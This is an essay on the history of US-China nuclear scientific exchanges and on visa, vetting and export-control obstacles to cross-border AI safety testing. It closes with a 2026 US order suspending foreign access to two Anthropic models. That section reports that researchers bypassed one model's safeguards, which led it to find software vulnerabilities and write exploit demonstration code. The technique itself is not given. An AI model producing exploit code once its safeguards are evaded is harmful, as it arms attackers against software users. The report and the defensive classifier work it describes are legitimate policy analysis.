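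Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the Russian institutes turned to civilian products such as lasers and medical devices in the 1990s, partly to pay their staff. He credits American assistance with helping Russia avoid a "nuclear security nightmare". This claim is hard to check because Russia's finances also recovered during the assistance programme.

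The recovery probably made Moscow less interested in the cooperation. Stanford FSI's *Renewing ties among American and Russian nuclear scientists* reports that in 2012 Russian scientists were already trying to persuade their government to restart it. Most of what remained ended in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. The scientists had come up with joint projects on their own initiative, but they couldn't continue them without official support.

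### American visitors at China's test site

The contacts with China were older. A Chinese delegation toured Los Alamos in July 1978. One of its members, the nuclear physicist Yang Fujia of Fudan University, spent much of the next 16 years bringing the laboratory together with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. In 1982 Yang got Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, into the Lop Nur test site, where no Westerner had been before. Agnew took home some rock cores for his former colleagues at Los Alamos, who wanted to analyse them to learn how the ground there transmitted seismic waves.

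Five Americans visited Lop Nur in 1990. Three had backgrounds in foreign intelligence analysis, and according to Hecker the Chinese knew that only the other two were full weapons scientists. The hosts presumably expected their guests to report everything they saw. In 1994 a Chinese group asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return. The Department of Energy refused but let them tour all three weapons laboratories.

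Hecker went to the academy's main site at Mianyang, in Sichuan, in October 1994, where he found primitive facilities and candid scientists. The visit gave the Americans their best view yet of China's weapons scientists, but their hosts kept secret a nuclear test that the academy carried out at Lop Nur that same week, while its director, Hu Side, was looking after Hecker in Mianyang. Hecker cites a 2025 book by Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, who writes that the test demonstrated principles for a more advanced generation of warheads.

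### How the two governments controlled the exchange

The programme got its formal authority from a July 1994 letter in which Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, asked the Department of Energy to set up scientific contacts between the American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) dates the programme from this letter. Hecker, whose proposal had reached the department some weeks earlier, says the letter authorised what scientists had been building for more than a decade.

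Einhorn suggested that the laboratories begin with only nuclear arms control and non-proliferation, and add other topics case by case. The Chinese scientists wanted a broader scope, and in October they gave Hecker a list of eight fields that included shock-wave physics, computational physics and laser fusion, all of which are useful to weapons designers. Hecker recommended starting with basic science because he thinks this is the best way to build trust. The State Department kept to the narrow scope.

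Prindle, who managed Sandia's China projects, describes oversight on both sides. The American scientists had to coordinate their contacts with a committee chaired by the State Department, which also included officials from the Defense and Energy departments, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the arms control agency. In China, a steering committee of academy scientists approved every contact, and until early 1998 a defence commission called COSTIND provided the money and gave final approval. Officials did not take part in the exchanges, which both sides described as unofficial. The Americans sent no money to China, and each side paid its own share.

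The laboratories also took their own precautions. A weapons laboratory normally checks the names of foreign visitors before they arrive, has a host escort them and keeps them out of classified areas. A classification officer reads papers and slides before anyone presents them. Los Alamos had kept some research facilities outside its classified areas since the Manhattan Project, so it could show visitors a good deal without letting them near weapons work.

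These precautions protect classified facts but do little to stop a visitor from learning how a good laboratory is organised, which Hecker believes was the main reason the Chinese came. In the following decades the academy rebuilt itself along American lines, with large experimental facilities, computer simulations to replace nuclear tests, and its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students by the end of 2021. Hecker tells this story to rebut the view that China got its weapons by theft. But if he is right, lawful visits to open institutions helped a rival build a better weapons laboratory, which could count against the exchanges. A ban on laboratory visits would probably have made little difference, though, because the academy had many other ways to learn the same things, including from Chinese scientists who came home after training in the West.

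### The vault in Beijing

After a series of workshops, the two sides began joint projects in 1997. In June, Livermore and Los Alamos started comparing atmospheric models with the academy's institute in Beijing, using data from the Chinese weather bureau. They wanted to trace airborne material to its source, which helps to monitor a nuclear test ban. In August, the Americans ran a workshop in Beijing on how weapons scientists advise a government on export controls. Eighteen of the academy's scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. According to Prindle, the US embassy valued the workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear complex.

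The largest project was a week-long demonstration of material protection in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute near Beijing. It took place in a vault-like room that held real nuclear material. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and instruments that measure the material without opening its container. The Americans brought intrusion sensors, a computer that displayed entries and alarms, and software for measuring the material and keeping account of it. Scientists from both countries had spent time at each other's laboratories to write the specifications. They hoped to persuade the audience of Chinese officials and nuclear industry managers to buy and use such systems.

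The Americans could see that the system worked in one room, but they did not learn how much material China had or how well the weapons academy guarded its own. Hecker still isn't sure how much of the technology reached the military sites.

China turned down a 1996 American proposal that both countries record the seismic signals from mining blasts and analyse them together, to keep test-ban monitors from mistaking them for nuclear tests. The academy said the work was outside its scope. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, worried that the data could help someone calculate the yields of those tests. This was reasonable, because recordings of known explosions could calibrate yield estimates for China as they had for the Soviet test site.

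### What the Cox committee alleged

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee under Representative Christopher Cox to find out whether two American satellite companies, Loral and Hughes, had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China knew details of the W-88, a modern American submarine warhead, and had some information about six other warheads. Investigators suspected the information came from the laboratories.

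The committee completed its classified report in January 1999. It concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons and could use parts of it in its next generation of missiles. The committee also suggested that American and Chinese weapons scientists had been meeting without proper control, according to the Livermore paper *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (September 1999). Neither charge proves the other, since China could have stolen the designs by other means and poorly controlled meetings would not necessarily have leaked them.

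In reply to the second charge, the Livermore paper states that "elaborate controls" governed the exchanges from the beginning, and that suspending the exchanges was a setback for arms control. The laboratory was defending itself, but Prindle had described the interagency committee in print in 1998, before the Cox committee reported. A system of control certainly existed, but neither account proves that everyone followed it on every visit.

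A group at Stanford University reviewed the whole report in a volume edited by Michael May, a former director of Livermore. The group complained that the committee made alarming claims without giving readers the evidence to judge how much China had learned from spies and how much from published sources. They wrote that "some important and relevant facts are wrong" and that several conclusions were unwarranted.

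### What China was shown to have obtained

The most authoritative assessment came in April 1999 from a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the Director of Central Intelligence. By Hecker's summary, the panel found that China had obtained classified warhead data by espionage, including at least basic design information on several modern American warheads, and that this had probably sped up China's later work. The panel thought China had more likely used the data to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It had so far seen no sign that the stolen data had changed the weapons China deployed.

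Nobody has publicly shown that the leak came through the laboratory exchanges. The official programme is an unlikely source, because the informant appeared in 1995, the year its steering groups first met, and its workshops did not begin until 1996. The dates do not rule out the earlier visits, which went back to 1978, but other places besides the laboratories also held warhead data. The Jeremiah panel asked for a separate assessment of the laboratories' foreign contacts and noted that these contacts might be valuable for safety and non-proliferation.

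The criminal case did not settle the matter either. On 6 March 1999 the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that it had fired him. Prosecutors charged the man, Wen Ho Lee, with moving large amounts of restricted data to an easily accessible computer, but never with giving anything to China. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge who released him apologised to him. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker does not think Lee was innocent, and says the plea understated years of egregious security violations. But he also says no one has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. Hecker directed the laboratory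 for most of the period in question and has an obvious interest in that conclusion, although the collapse of the espionage case supports it.

The committee's original investigation had a clearer outcome. The government charged both satellite companies with breaking the export rules for military technology, and one paid $14 million and the other $32 million.

### An apology neither side would write

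The scandal ended the programme. American agencies and members of Congress discouraged further exchanges, and the Chinese government cut off contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years. But American and Chinese regulators of civilian nuclear power kept working together.

In January 2004 Hu Side told Hecker that he wanted to resume the cooperation. But General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of China's nuclear weapons research, first wanted a letter from a senior American official saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, who headed the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, tried to get one. He could get officials in Washington to agree that the cooperation had been legal, but not that it had benefited both countries, because too many of them believed the Cox Report. Hu explained that the general would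 not give way because the Chinese public had also believed the report, and the country's weapons pioneers found that even friends and relatives now regarded them as copyists.

Cooperation did resume with China's civilian institutes. The two countries held another demonstration of nuclear material protection in Beijing in 2005, and before the 2008 Olympics they improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive sources. They also set up a large training centre for nuclear security, which opened in 2016. The weapons academy mostly did not take part. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported a proposal by Hui Zhang to resume the laboratory exchanges, beginning with less sensitive work. Nothing came of the proposal. By July 2026, strategic competition had derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat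 Initiative, an American non-profit, which was holding unofficial talks at the training centre to keep experts in touch.

After the break, the Chinese academy continued to work with the Russian weapons laboratories, as it had since the early 1990s. In 2020 its president wrote to them about their long and continuing cooperation. Hecker concludes from Russian publications that this work has dealt mainly with science relevant to weapons, not with the security and safeguards topics that Washington had approved. The break left the United States without insight into the academy, which still had a partner that demanded less of it.

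### Ding's argument about simple and complex safety devices

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that how much contact it takes to make a rival's weapons safer depends on the technology. If a safety device is simple, one country can describe it and the other can build its own version from the description. A complex device is harder to share because engineers have to fit it to a particular weapon, and much of what they know is not written down. Engineers from both sides would have to work closely together, which risks exposing each side's sensitive information. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews comparisons between nuclear technology and AI, summarises his conclusion that more complex technologies take more technical cooperation and mutual trust to share.

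His main example is the *permissive action link*, a coded lock that prevents anyone from detonating a warhead without authorisation. The first ones were essentially combination locks attached to the weapon. American officials discussed them publicly in the early 1960s, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt the idea. Later versions are built into the warhead's electronics. To help a rival install one of these, an engineer might need to know how the rival's warhead works, and might reveal how to defeat the American lock.

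China asked for help with such locks during Agnew's visit to Lop Nur. He took the request to Washington, where the Department of Energy turned it down, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it. The legal argument looks weak, because the treaty's ban on assistance is meant to prevent new nuclear states, and China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, already counted as a nuclear power under the treaty's definition. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. Officials do not seem to have asked whether a general description would have been enough, so we can learn little about Ding's distinction from the episode. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had got help with the locks from Russia instead.

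Other proposals from the Chinese programme are a better test.

| Proposal | Would a description have been enough? | What joint work might have exposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material protection at a civilian institute | No, the scientists had to design the system together | The layout and contents of one room | Demonstrated in 1998 |
| Joint analysis of mining blasts | Nearly, since it needed only recordings | The yields of past Chinese tests | China declined |
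| Safer explosives in warheads | Probably not | Warhead designs on both sides | Never became a joint project |

The demonstration supports the first half of Ding's argument, because the system was complex and the scientists had to work side by side to build it. But they did so without much trust between their governments, because they worked in a civilian building with few secrets to expose. The technology for the mining blasts was simple, yet the Chinese still refused because the data could reveal a secret. The risk of exposing secrets seems to matter more than a project's complexity, although complex projects will often expose more.

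The third row suggests another limit, which is that a capable rival may get a complex safety technology on its own. China told the Americans that it wanted to make its warheads safer, and in July 1996 it tested a device with explosives that are much less likely to go off in an accident. It did so without a joint programme, though it needed a nuclear explosion to do it. In such cases, the question is whether help would have brought the technology sooner.

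Trust was also scarce when the Russian programme began in 1992, as the two countries' weapons scientists had spent their careers preparing to fight each other. But the Americans and Russians were closer in knowledge than the Americans and Chinese. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45. Hecker says the Americans worked with the Russians as peers, while the Chinese had more to learn. The Russians could also start with basic science and move on to sensitive subjects once people knew each other, a route the State Department closed to the Chinese. This suggests that joint work can build trust as well as depend on it. Still, Russia's need for money and America's fear of stolen plutonium may explain the difference between the two programmes just as well.

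*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* applies Ding's argument to AI safety, including proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". By his reasoning, a laboratory could share a written method for testing models fairly easily, but sharing a safeguard built into an unpublished model might require giving access to the weights. The mining blasts suggest that some simple exchanges will be difficult too. A single test score can be sensitive if it shows a rival how well a country's best model finds flaws in military software.

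## Visas, security vetting and permission to travel

Some joint safety work requires scientists to cross a border, for example to watch a rival's test or to learn in person how another laboratory gets the best performance out of a model. In the 1980s Soviet seismologists waited much longer for American visas than their hosts had waited for an export licence, and Chinese AI researchers face similar trouble today.

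A hypothetical researcher at a university in Beijing tests language models for dangerous abilities. An American university and a British one have each offered her a year's work, and an American colleague plans to visit her in return.

### From Beijing to an American laboratory

She applies for an exchange visa at the US embassy, where a consular officer interviews her and decides whether to grant it. According to *Security Advisory Opinions Taking Longer*, by the law firm Law and Border, the officer should refuse anyone he has reason to believe may break American laws against exporting sensitive goods, technology or information. Since the deemed-export rule covers what her hosts show her in California, the officer has to guess what she will see in the laboratory and what she intends to do with it.

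A consular officer who has doubts about an applicant asks Washington for a security advisory opinion. The review for possible export violations is called Visas Mantis and involves several agencies. The State Department keeps a list of sensitive fields to help officers decide whom to refer. An older version of its *Technology Alert List* guidance also required officers to refer applicants who worried them for other reasons. In some cases, officers could finish processing the visa after ten working days if Washington had not told them to stop.

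The wait has varied widely. Congress's audit office, GAO, reported an average of 67 days in February 2004, and by that November the average had fallen to about 15. At another time the embassy in Beijing gave an average of six to seven weeks, which Law and Border attributed to a staff shortage in Washington. An official later told the Associated Press that more Chinese graduate students in science and technology would need clearance from several agencies and that each case would take months, according to Law and Border's *More Chinese Student Visa Applicants Will Be Subject to Security-Related Delays*. A laboratory can't easily plan a joint test when clearance could take two weeks or months. There seems to be no public figure for the share of Mantis reviews that end in refusal.

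A Chinese researcher's background may rule out a visa before any review. Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, denies student and exchange visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers who have studied at, worked for or been funded by an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy of using civilian technology for military ends. It exempts undergraduates and green card holders. The government has not published a list of these organisations, though universities with close ties to the Chinese military are the obvious candidates. If the researcher took her first degree at one of them, the proclamation probably bars her, even if her American hosts publish everything they do. In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year.

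In 2025 the Trump administration made conflicting announcements about Chinese students. In May Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would "aggressively revoke" their visas, including those of students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. By the end of August Trump was talking about welcoming 600,000 Chinese students, according to a headline listed in Boise State University's *Export control links*. Neither statement amended Proclamation 10043, which has no end date. In April 2026 The Wire China reported that American scientists still named visa restrictions as an obstacle to working with Chinese colleagues.

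Since April 2025, a section of the annual US defence act has barred Chinese citizens, even those with visas, from the non-public areas of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories, unless they hold a green card or the energy secretary grants a waiver. In the 1990s, those laboratories could decide which unclassified buildings to show Chinese visitors. The Energy Department's other laboratories still check foreign visitors case by case.

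### From Beijing to a British university

She needs a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) before she can apply for a work visa for the British post. The scheme is meant to keep knowledge useful for advanced conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction from people who might misuse it. The UK Government's *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* lists artificial intelligence and computer science among the research subjects it covers. The University of Oxford's staff guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, warns that a project in another field, such as medical research, can also need a certificate if it has an AI component.

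The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) decides whether to grant a researcher an Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) certificate. She applies online, free of charge, with a research statement agreed with the university, a list of her publications, details of her funding and the names of two referees. The FCDO's guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, gives a processing time of at least 30 working days, or six weeks, with no fast track. If the office refuses her, she can appeal by email, or wait 90 days and apply again for the same research. She needs a new certificate if the content of her project changes, which is awkward for safety testing, where a surprising result often leads to a different experiment.

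The scheme has some odd gaps. It applies only to employers that also hold a licence to sponsor students, such as universities. A private AI company normally has no reason to hold one. The researcher could therefore presumably join a commercial laboratory in London, with access to unpublished models, without the certificate she would need for open research at Oxford. She would not need the certificate at a university either if she held a Global Talent visa, which is for leading researchers. Taught master's courses in AI are also exempt, but research degrees are not.

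The UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the numbers of approvals and refusals below, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| ATAS decisions in 2025 | Approved | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23,999 | 997 | 4.0% |
| Researchers | 4,371 | 346 | 7.3% |
| Total | 28,370 | 1,343 | 4.5% |

The Foreign Office put the 2024 refusal rate at about 3 per cent, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* (2026), though it may have divided refusals by all applications rather than by decisions. None of these figures shows how likely a Chinese AI researcher is to be refused. Citing national security, the government declined to release figures for Chinese citizens in a written answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament. A 2023 *Guardian* article, quoted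 in Slashdot's *1,100 Scientists and Students Barred From UK Amid China Crackdown*, used data from universities including Oxford, Cambridge and Imperial College to suggest that most of the academics refused at those universities were Chinese. But most applicants may also have been Chinese, in which case their refusal rate was not necessarily unusual.

Most applicants get an answer on time. Of the 33,945 applications received between 1 January and 13 November 2025, 670 (about 2 per cent) took longer than 30 working days, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025). But in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 13th January 2026* (2026), a minister said that complex or potentially high-risk cases may need further checks, some of them outside the department's control. A Chinese AI specialist is probably more likely than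 most applicants to be such a case. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP who called the debate, had seen delays of up to six months at the University of St Andrews. In 2023 the Russell Group of leading universities complained in *ATAS vetting scheme delays deterring talent and putting research projects at risk* that researchers had withdrawn from projects and businesses had pulled investment because of the delays.

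The checks can also make it hard for people already in Britain to travel abroad. A Syrian academic at St Andrews was renewing his visa when his father died. He asked for permission to travel but got no answer until after the funeral. He still wanted to go home to his family, but officials told him that if he left he would have to restart both his visa and ATAS applications. The Foreign Office finished his check in 14 days once it heard about the case. A Chinese researcher in the same position would presumably have to turn down a conference abroad or a meeting with former colleagues in Beijing.

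### Leaving China and visiting it

The researcher also has to be allowed to leave China. The country's exit and entry law lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving if they judge that the departure may endanger national security or interests. Most of what is known about the law's use on AI specialists comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

In February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. According to its sources, officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or be detained by the Americans as bargaining chips. The following month *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand their passports to the company. Neither report establishes how many people the restrictions cover or whether they would apply to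 university researchers in AI safety.

The Chinese founders of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, had moved the company to Singapore before Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy it. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese export and investment rules. The *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the authorities then stopped two of the founders from leaving China. If the report is right, founders who move a company abroad are still subject to Beijing's control when they come home. But the dispute was over the sale of a company, so it is weak evidence of how China would treat a scientist going to a joint safety test.

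Her American colleague faces fewer formal obstacles. A Chinese consulate decides on his visa, and China seems to publish neither a vetting scheme like ATAS nor refusal figures. For a short workshop he may not need a visa, because Americans on their way to a third country can stay for up to ten days without one. He is more likely to worry about being allowed to leave. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data that bear on national security, without saying clearly which ones do. In July 2025 the State Department confirmed that China had stopped an employee of the US Patent and Trademark Office from leaving after a private visit. Taking a laptop with confidential evaluation code on it also counts as exporting the code.

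### The science agreement of December 2024

The United States and China have had an agreement on scientific cooperation since 1979. In December 2024 they renewed it for five years, backdated to that August. According to the State Department, the amended agreement covers basic research between the two governments and adds provisions on researcher safety and data sharing. It does not support the development of critical and emerging technologies, a category in which the US government includes AI.

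The agreement might cover a joint study by government scientists on the statistics of testing, for example, but it probably would not cover a joint test of an advanced model. It also doesn't help anyone get a visa. Universities and private groups don't need the agreement to work together, so its renewal mattered less to most AI safety researchers than the visa rules did.

### Effects on joint papers and on careers

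Joint work has declined since these rules tightened, although it is hard to say how much of the decline they caused. According to The Wire China, Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that the share written jointly by Chinese and American researchers had been falling in recent years, and that the partnership in AI had peaked in 2019. Part of this fall may reflect growth in China's total output, which can shrink the share of joint papers even if their number holds steady. Authors based in China led 40 per cent of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, double the figure for 2020. The pandemic, which began just after the peak, may also have contributed.

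*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by the economists Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, comes closer to isolating a cause. They used CVs and publication records to compare how the careers of ethnically Chinese researchers and other researchers changed as tensions rose. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who enrolled became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. More of them went to other English-speaking countries instead. Tensions also seem to have made ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States 2 to 6 per cent less productive.

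*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), a survey by Yu Xie and colleagues of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, found that 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, which would have inflated these figures. Many respondents had lived through the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022 and led to charges against some academics.

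Neither study measures the effect of visa refusals on their own. The graduate students in the first study made their choices before Proclamation 10043. Fear may matter as much as the rules, because it also affects people the rules don't stop. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that colleagues worried about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. Another professor, at a leading public university, said he could hardly find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University any more. If his experience is typical, the people who could most easily have linked the two countries' safety research are now training elsewhere.

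### What vetting can and cannot prevent

The worry behind these rules has a factual basis. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China. *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, describes a professor at an American university who shared genetic data with Chinese researchers. China's Ministry of Public Security later used the data to profile and track Uighurs. The chip-design company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for illegally exporting its tools to a Chinese military university, according to a headline in Boise State's collection.

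Visa checks would probably not have stopped any of these transfers. Ding took the files as an employee, years after joining Google. The professor sent data, and Cadence sold software. Visa officers can only stop people, and they have to judge applicants before any transfer takes place.

The better argument for vetting is that visitors learn by working alongside experts. "Once sensitive knowledge is shared, it cannot be recovered," said Seema Malhotra, the British minister who answered the January debate. The history of China's weapons academy supports her, if Hecker is right that its scientists learned how to run a modern laboratory largely from lawful visits. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by a Republican-led committee of the House of Representatives, names the same academy, along with universities that serve China's military, among the partners in research that the Defense Department funded.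 *Containment Breach*, from the same committee, makes a similar charge about research funded by the Energy Department. Both reports document connections more than losses. The Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank that campaigns for tighter controls, found hundreds of scientists from military-linked Chinese universities working in sensitive fields in Britain, but did not accuse them of stealing anything.

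How much a visitor could take home depends on the host. A researcher who spends a year at a company that builds advanced models may learn unpublished training methods. At a university group that publishes its tests, she mostly learns about work before it is published and gains some practical skill. Proclamation 10043 does not account for this difference, because it is based on where she studied and who funded her. ATAS vetting is based on the project, which is more sensible, but it does not cover most of the companies that hold the secrets.

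### Meeting in a third country

When neither side can easily visit the other, they can meet somewhere else. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings between leading scientists, convened five times between October 2023 and early 2026, at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. None of the meetings was in the United States. The difficulty of getting American visas would have been a good reason to avoid it, though the organisers may have had others. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by the international relations graduate Yaqi Li, also points to Singapore, which hosted a conference in April 2025 and is a venue acceptable to both governments.

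These venues suit discussion better than testing. Britain's ATAS requirement applies to study and research, so a Chinese scientist who comes to London for two days of talks presumably needs only a visitor visa. If she comes to run an experiment at a university, she needs a certificate first, even for a short stay. ScandAsia's *Danish universities reject Chinese researchers over espionage concerns* (2025) reports that Aarhus University in Denmark screens all applicants from China, Russia and Iran, and had rejected 24 of them on security grounds. American export law also applies in third countries, so an American who explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague over dinner in Singapore still needs a licence.

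Large conferences have begun to spread out geographically too. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, added a second site in Mexico City to its 2025 meeting in San Diego, partly for authors who could not get American visas. It chose Sydney for December 2026, although a dispute over sanctions has made some Chinese researchers reluctant to submit papers. A second site lets more people present their work, but a Chinese author in Mexico City and an American in San Diego may never meet.

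Remote work avoids the need for visas. Two teams can run the same test on an open-weight model in their own countries and compare the results by video call. However, they learn less than they would from a visit, particularly about *elicitation*, the techniques for getting a model's best performance during a test. These techniques often depend on small choices that nobody writes down. If the two teams get different scores, they may need to exchange every prompt and setting to find out why, and export rules again apply to any confidential code they share.

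## Two restrictions imposed and withdrawn in 2026

Researchers who test a model remotely don't need visas, but they still need access to the model and somewhere to publish their results. American restrictions threatened both in 2026. In March the NeurIPS conference announced that it would refuse papers from institutions under American sanctions, but it withdrew the rule four days later, calling it a mistake. In June the US government barred all foreigners from accessing two models made by Anthropic, an American AI developer, and lifted the ban after 18 days.

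### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for the general public, blocks many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and went only to selected partners, for finding and repairing software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards.

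At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

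The department seems to have used its power to impose a licence requirement by letter. The exact legal basis is unclear, because Anthropic's statements mention "national security authorities" but do not identify a regulation. That basis is also open to doubt, because Fable 5's users never receive the weights, and the department had long advised that providing computing capacity over the internet is not an export. According to National Law Review, however, access through a company's software is the export of a service, and letting a foreign employee in the United States use the model could be a deemed export.

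The order, as Anthropic described it, was much broader than the ordinary deemed-export rule. It treated foreigners from every country alike, and Anthropic mentioned no exception for green card holders.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require Anthropic to switch the models off for Americans. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company did so because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many people also reach such models through another firm's software, which sends requests automatically, so the model's developer may not know who is asking.

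### The government's case and the company's

The government published little of its reasoning. According to Anthropic, officials acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and written code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic's own claims support some caution. The company describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same abilities, and only its safeguards prevent users from accessing them. Chow reported that Anthropic had warned that without these safeguards Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage", and the company concedes that perfect safeguards are probably impossible. An official who heard that someone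 had bypassed them could reasonably want to stop access before finding out how serious the problem was.

Anthropic replied that the problem was minor. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, the reported technique gave foreign attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and its first statement left out the demonstration code, which it first mentioned in its account of 30 June. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

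The choice of an export control is harder to defend than the decision to act. Americans can also get around a model's safeguards, so the order would have left much of the risk in place if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. The government may have used export law because it was the fastest tool available. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process for doing so. Relations between the two were already poor because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, as Zafar (2026) recalls in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*. He offers no evidence that this dispute led to the order.

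### How access returned

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, which Zafar puts at more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes sense if officials worried mainly about unknown users, since they could check the Mythos recipients by name.

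Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter for requests. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

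Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, though Anthropic had released the model without such approval three days before the order. The company has since announced that it will give the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, technical staff to help its testers, and computing power for joint research. It made no similar promise to AISI or any other foreign institute in that announcement.

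### Foreign safety staff and British testers

Little is known about how the order affected safety work inside Anthropic. The company confirmed that the order covered foreign employees, but did not say in either of its statements how many there were or what they did while it was in force. Taken literally, the order would have stopped a British engineer who had helped build Fable 5's safeguards from using the model to repair them.

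The new classifier was ready within 18 days, so some of the company's staff must still have been able to work with the model. Presumably American staff did most of this work, unless the government licensed some of their foreign colleagues. If it did not, the order excluded some of the people best placed to fix the weakness in the safeguards that had prompted it.

AISI probably lost access too, because it is part of a foreign government and Anthropic mentioned no exception for allies or safety testers. The permission of 26 June covered only American organisations. AISI still had its results from before the launch, but without separate permission it could not have tested the new classifier until the controls ended. Anthropic credits CAISI with testing both the old and the new safeguards but does not mention AISI at that stage.

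Britain is about as close a partner as the United States has in this work. A Chinese team testing a closed American model would depend on the same kind of access, and the US government would have more reason to withdraw it. Testing before release gave no protection either, because the government had taken part in the tests of Fable 5 and still issued the order three days after launch. Researchers who have downloaded an open-weight model are in a much safer position, since nobody can switch off their copy.

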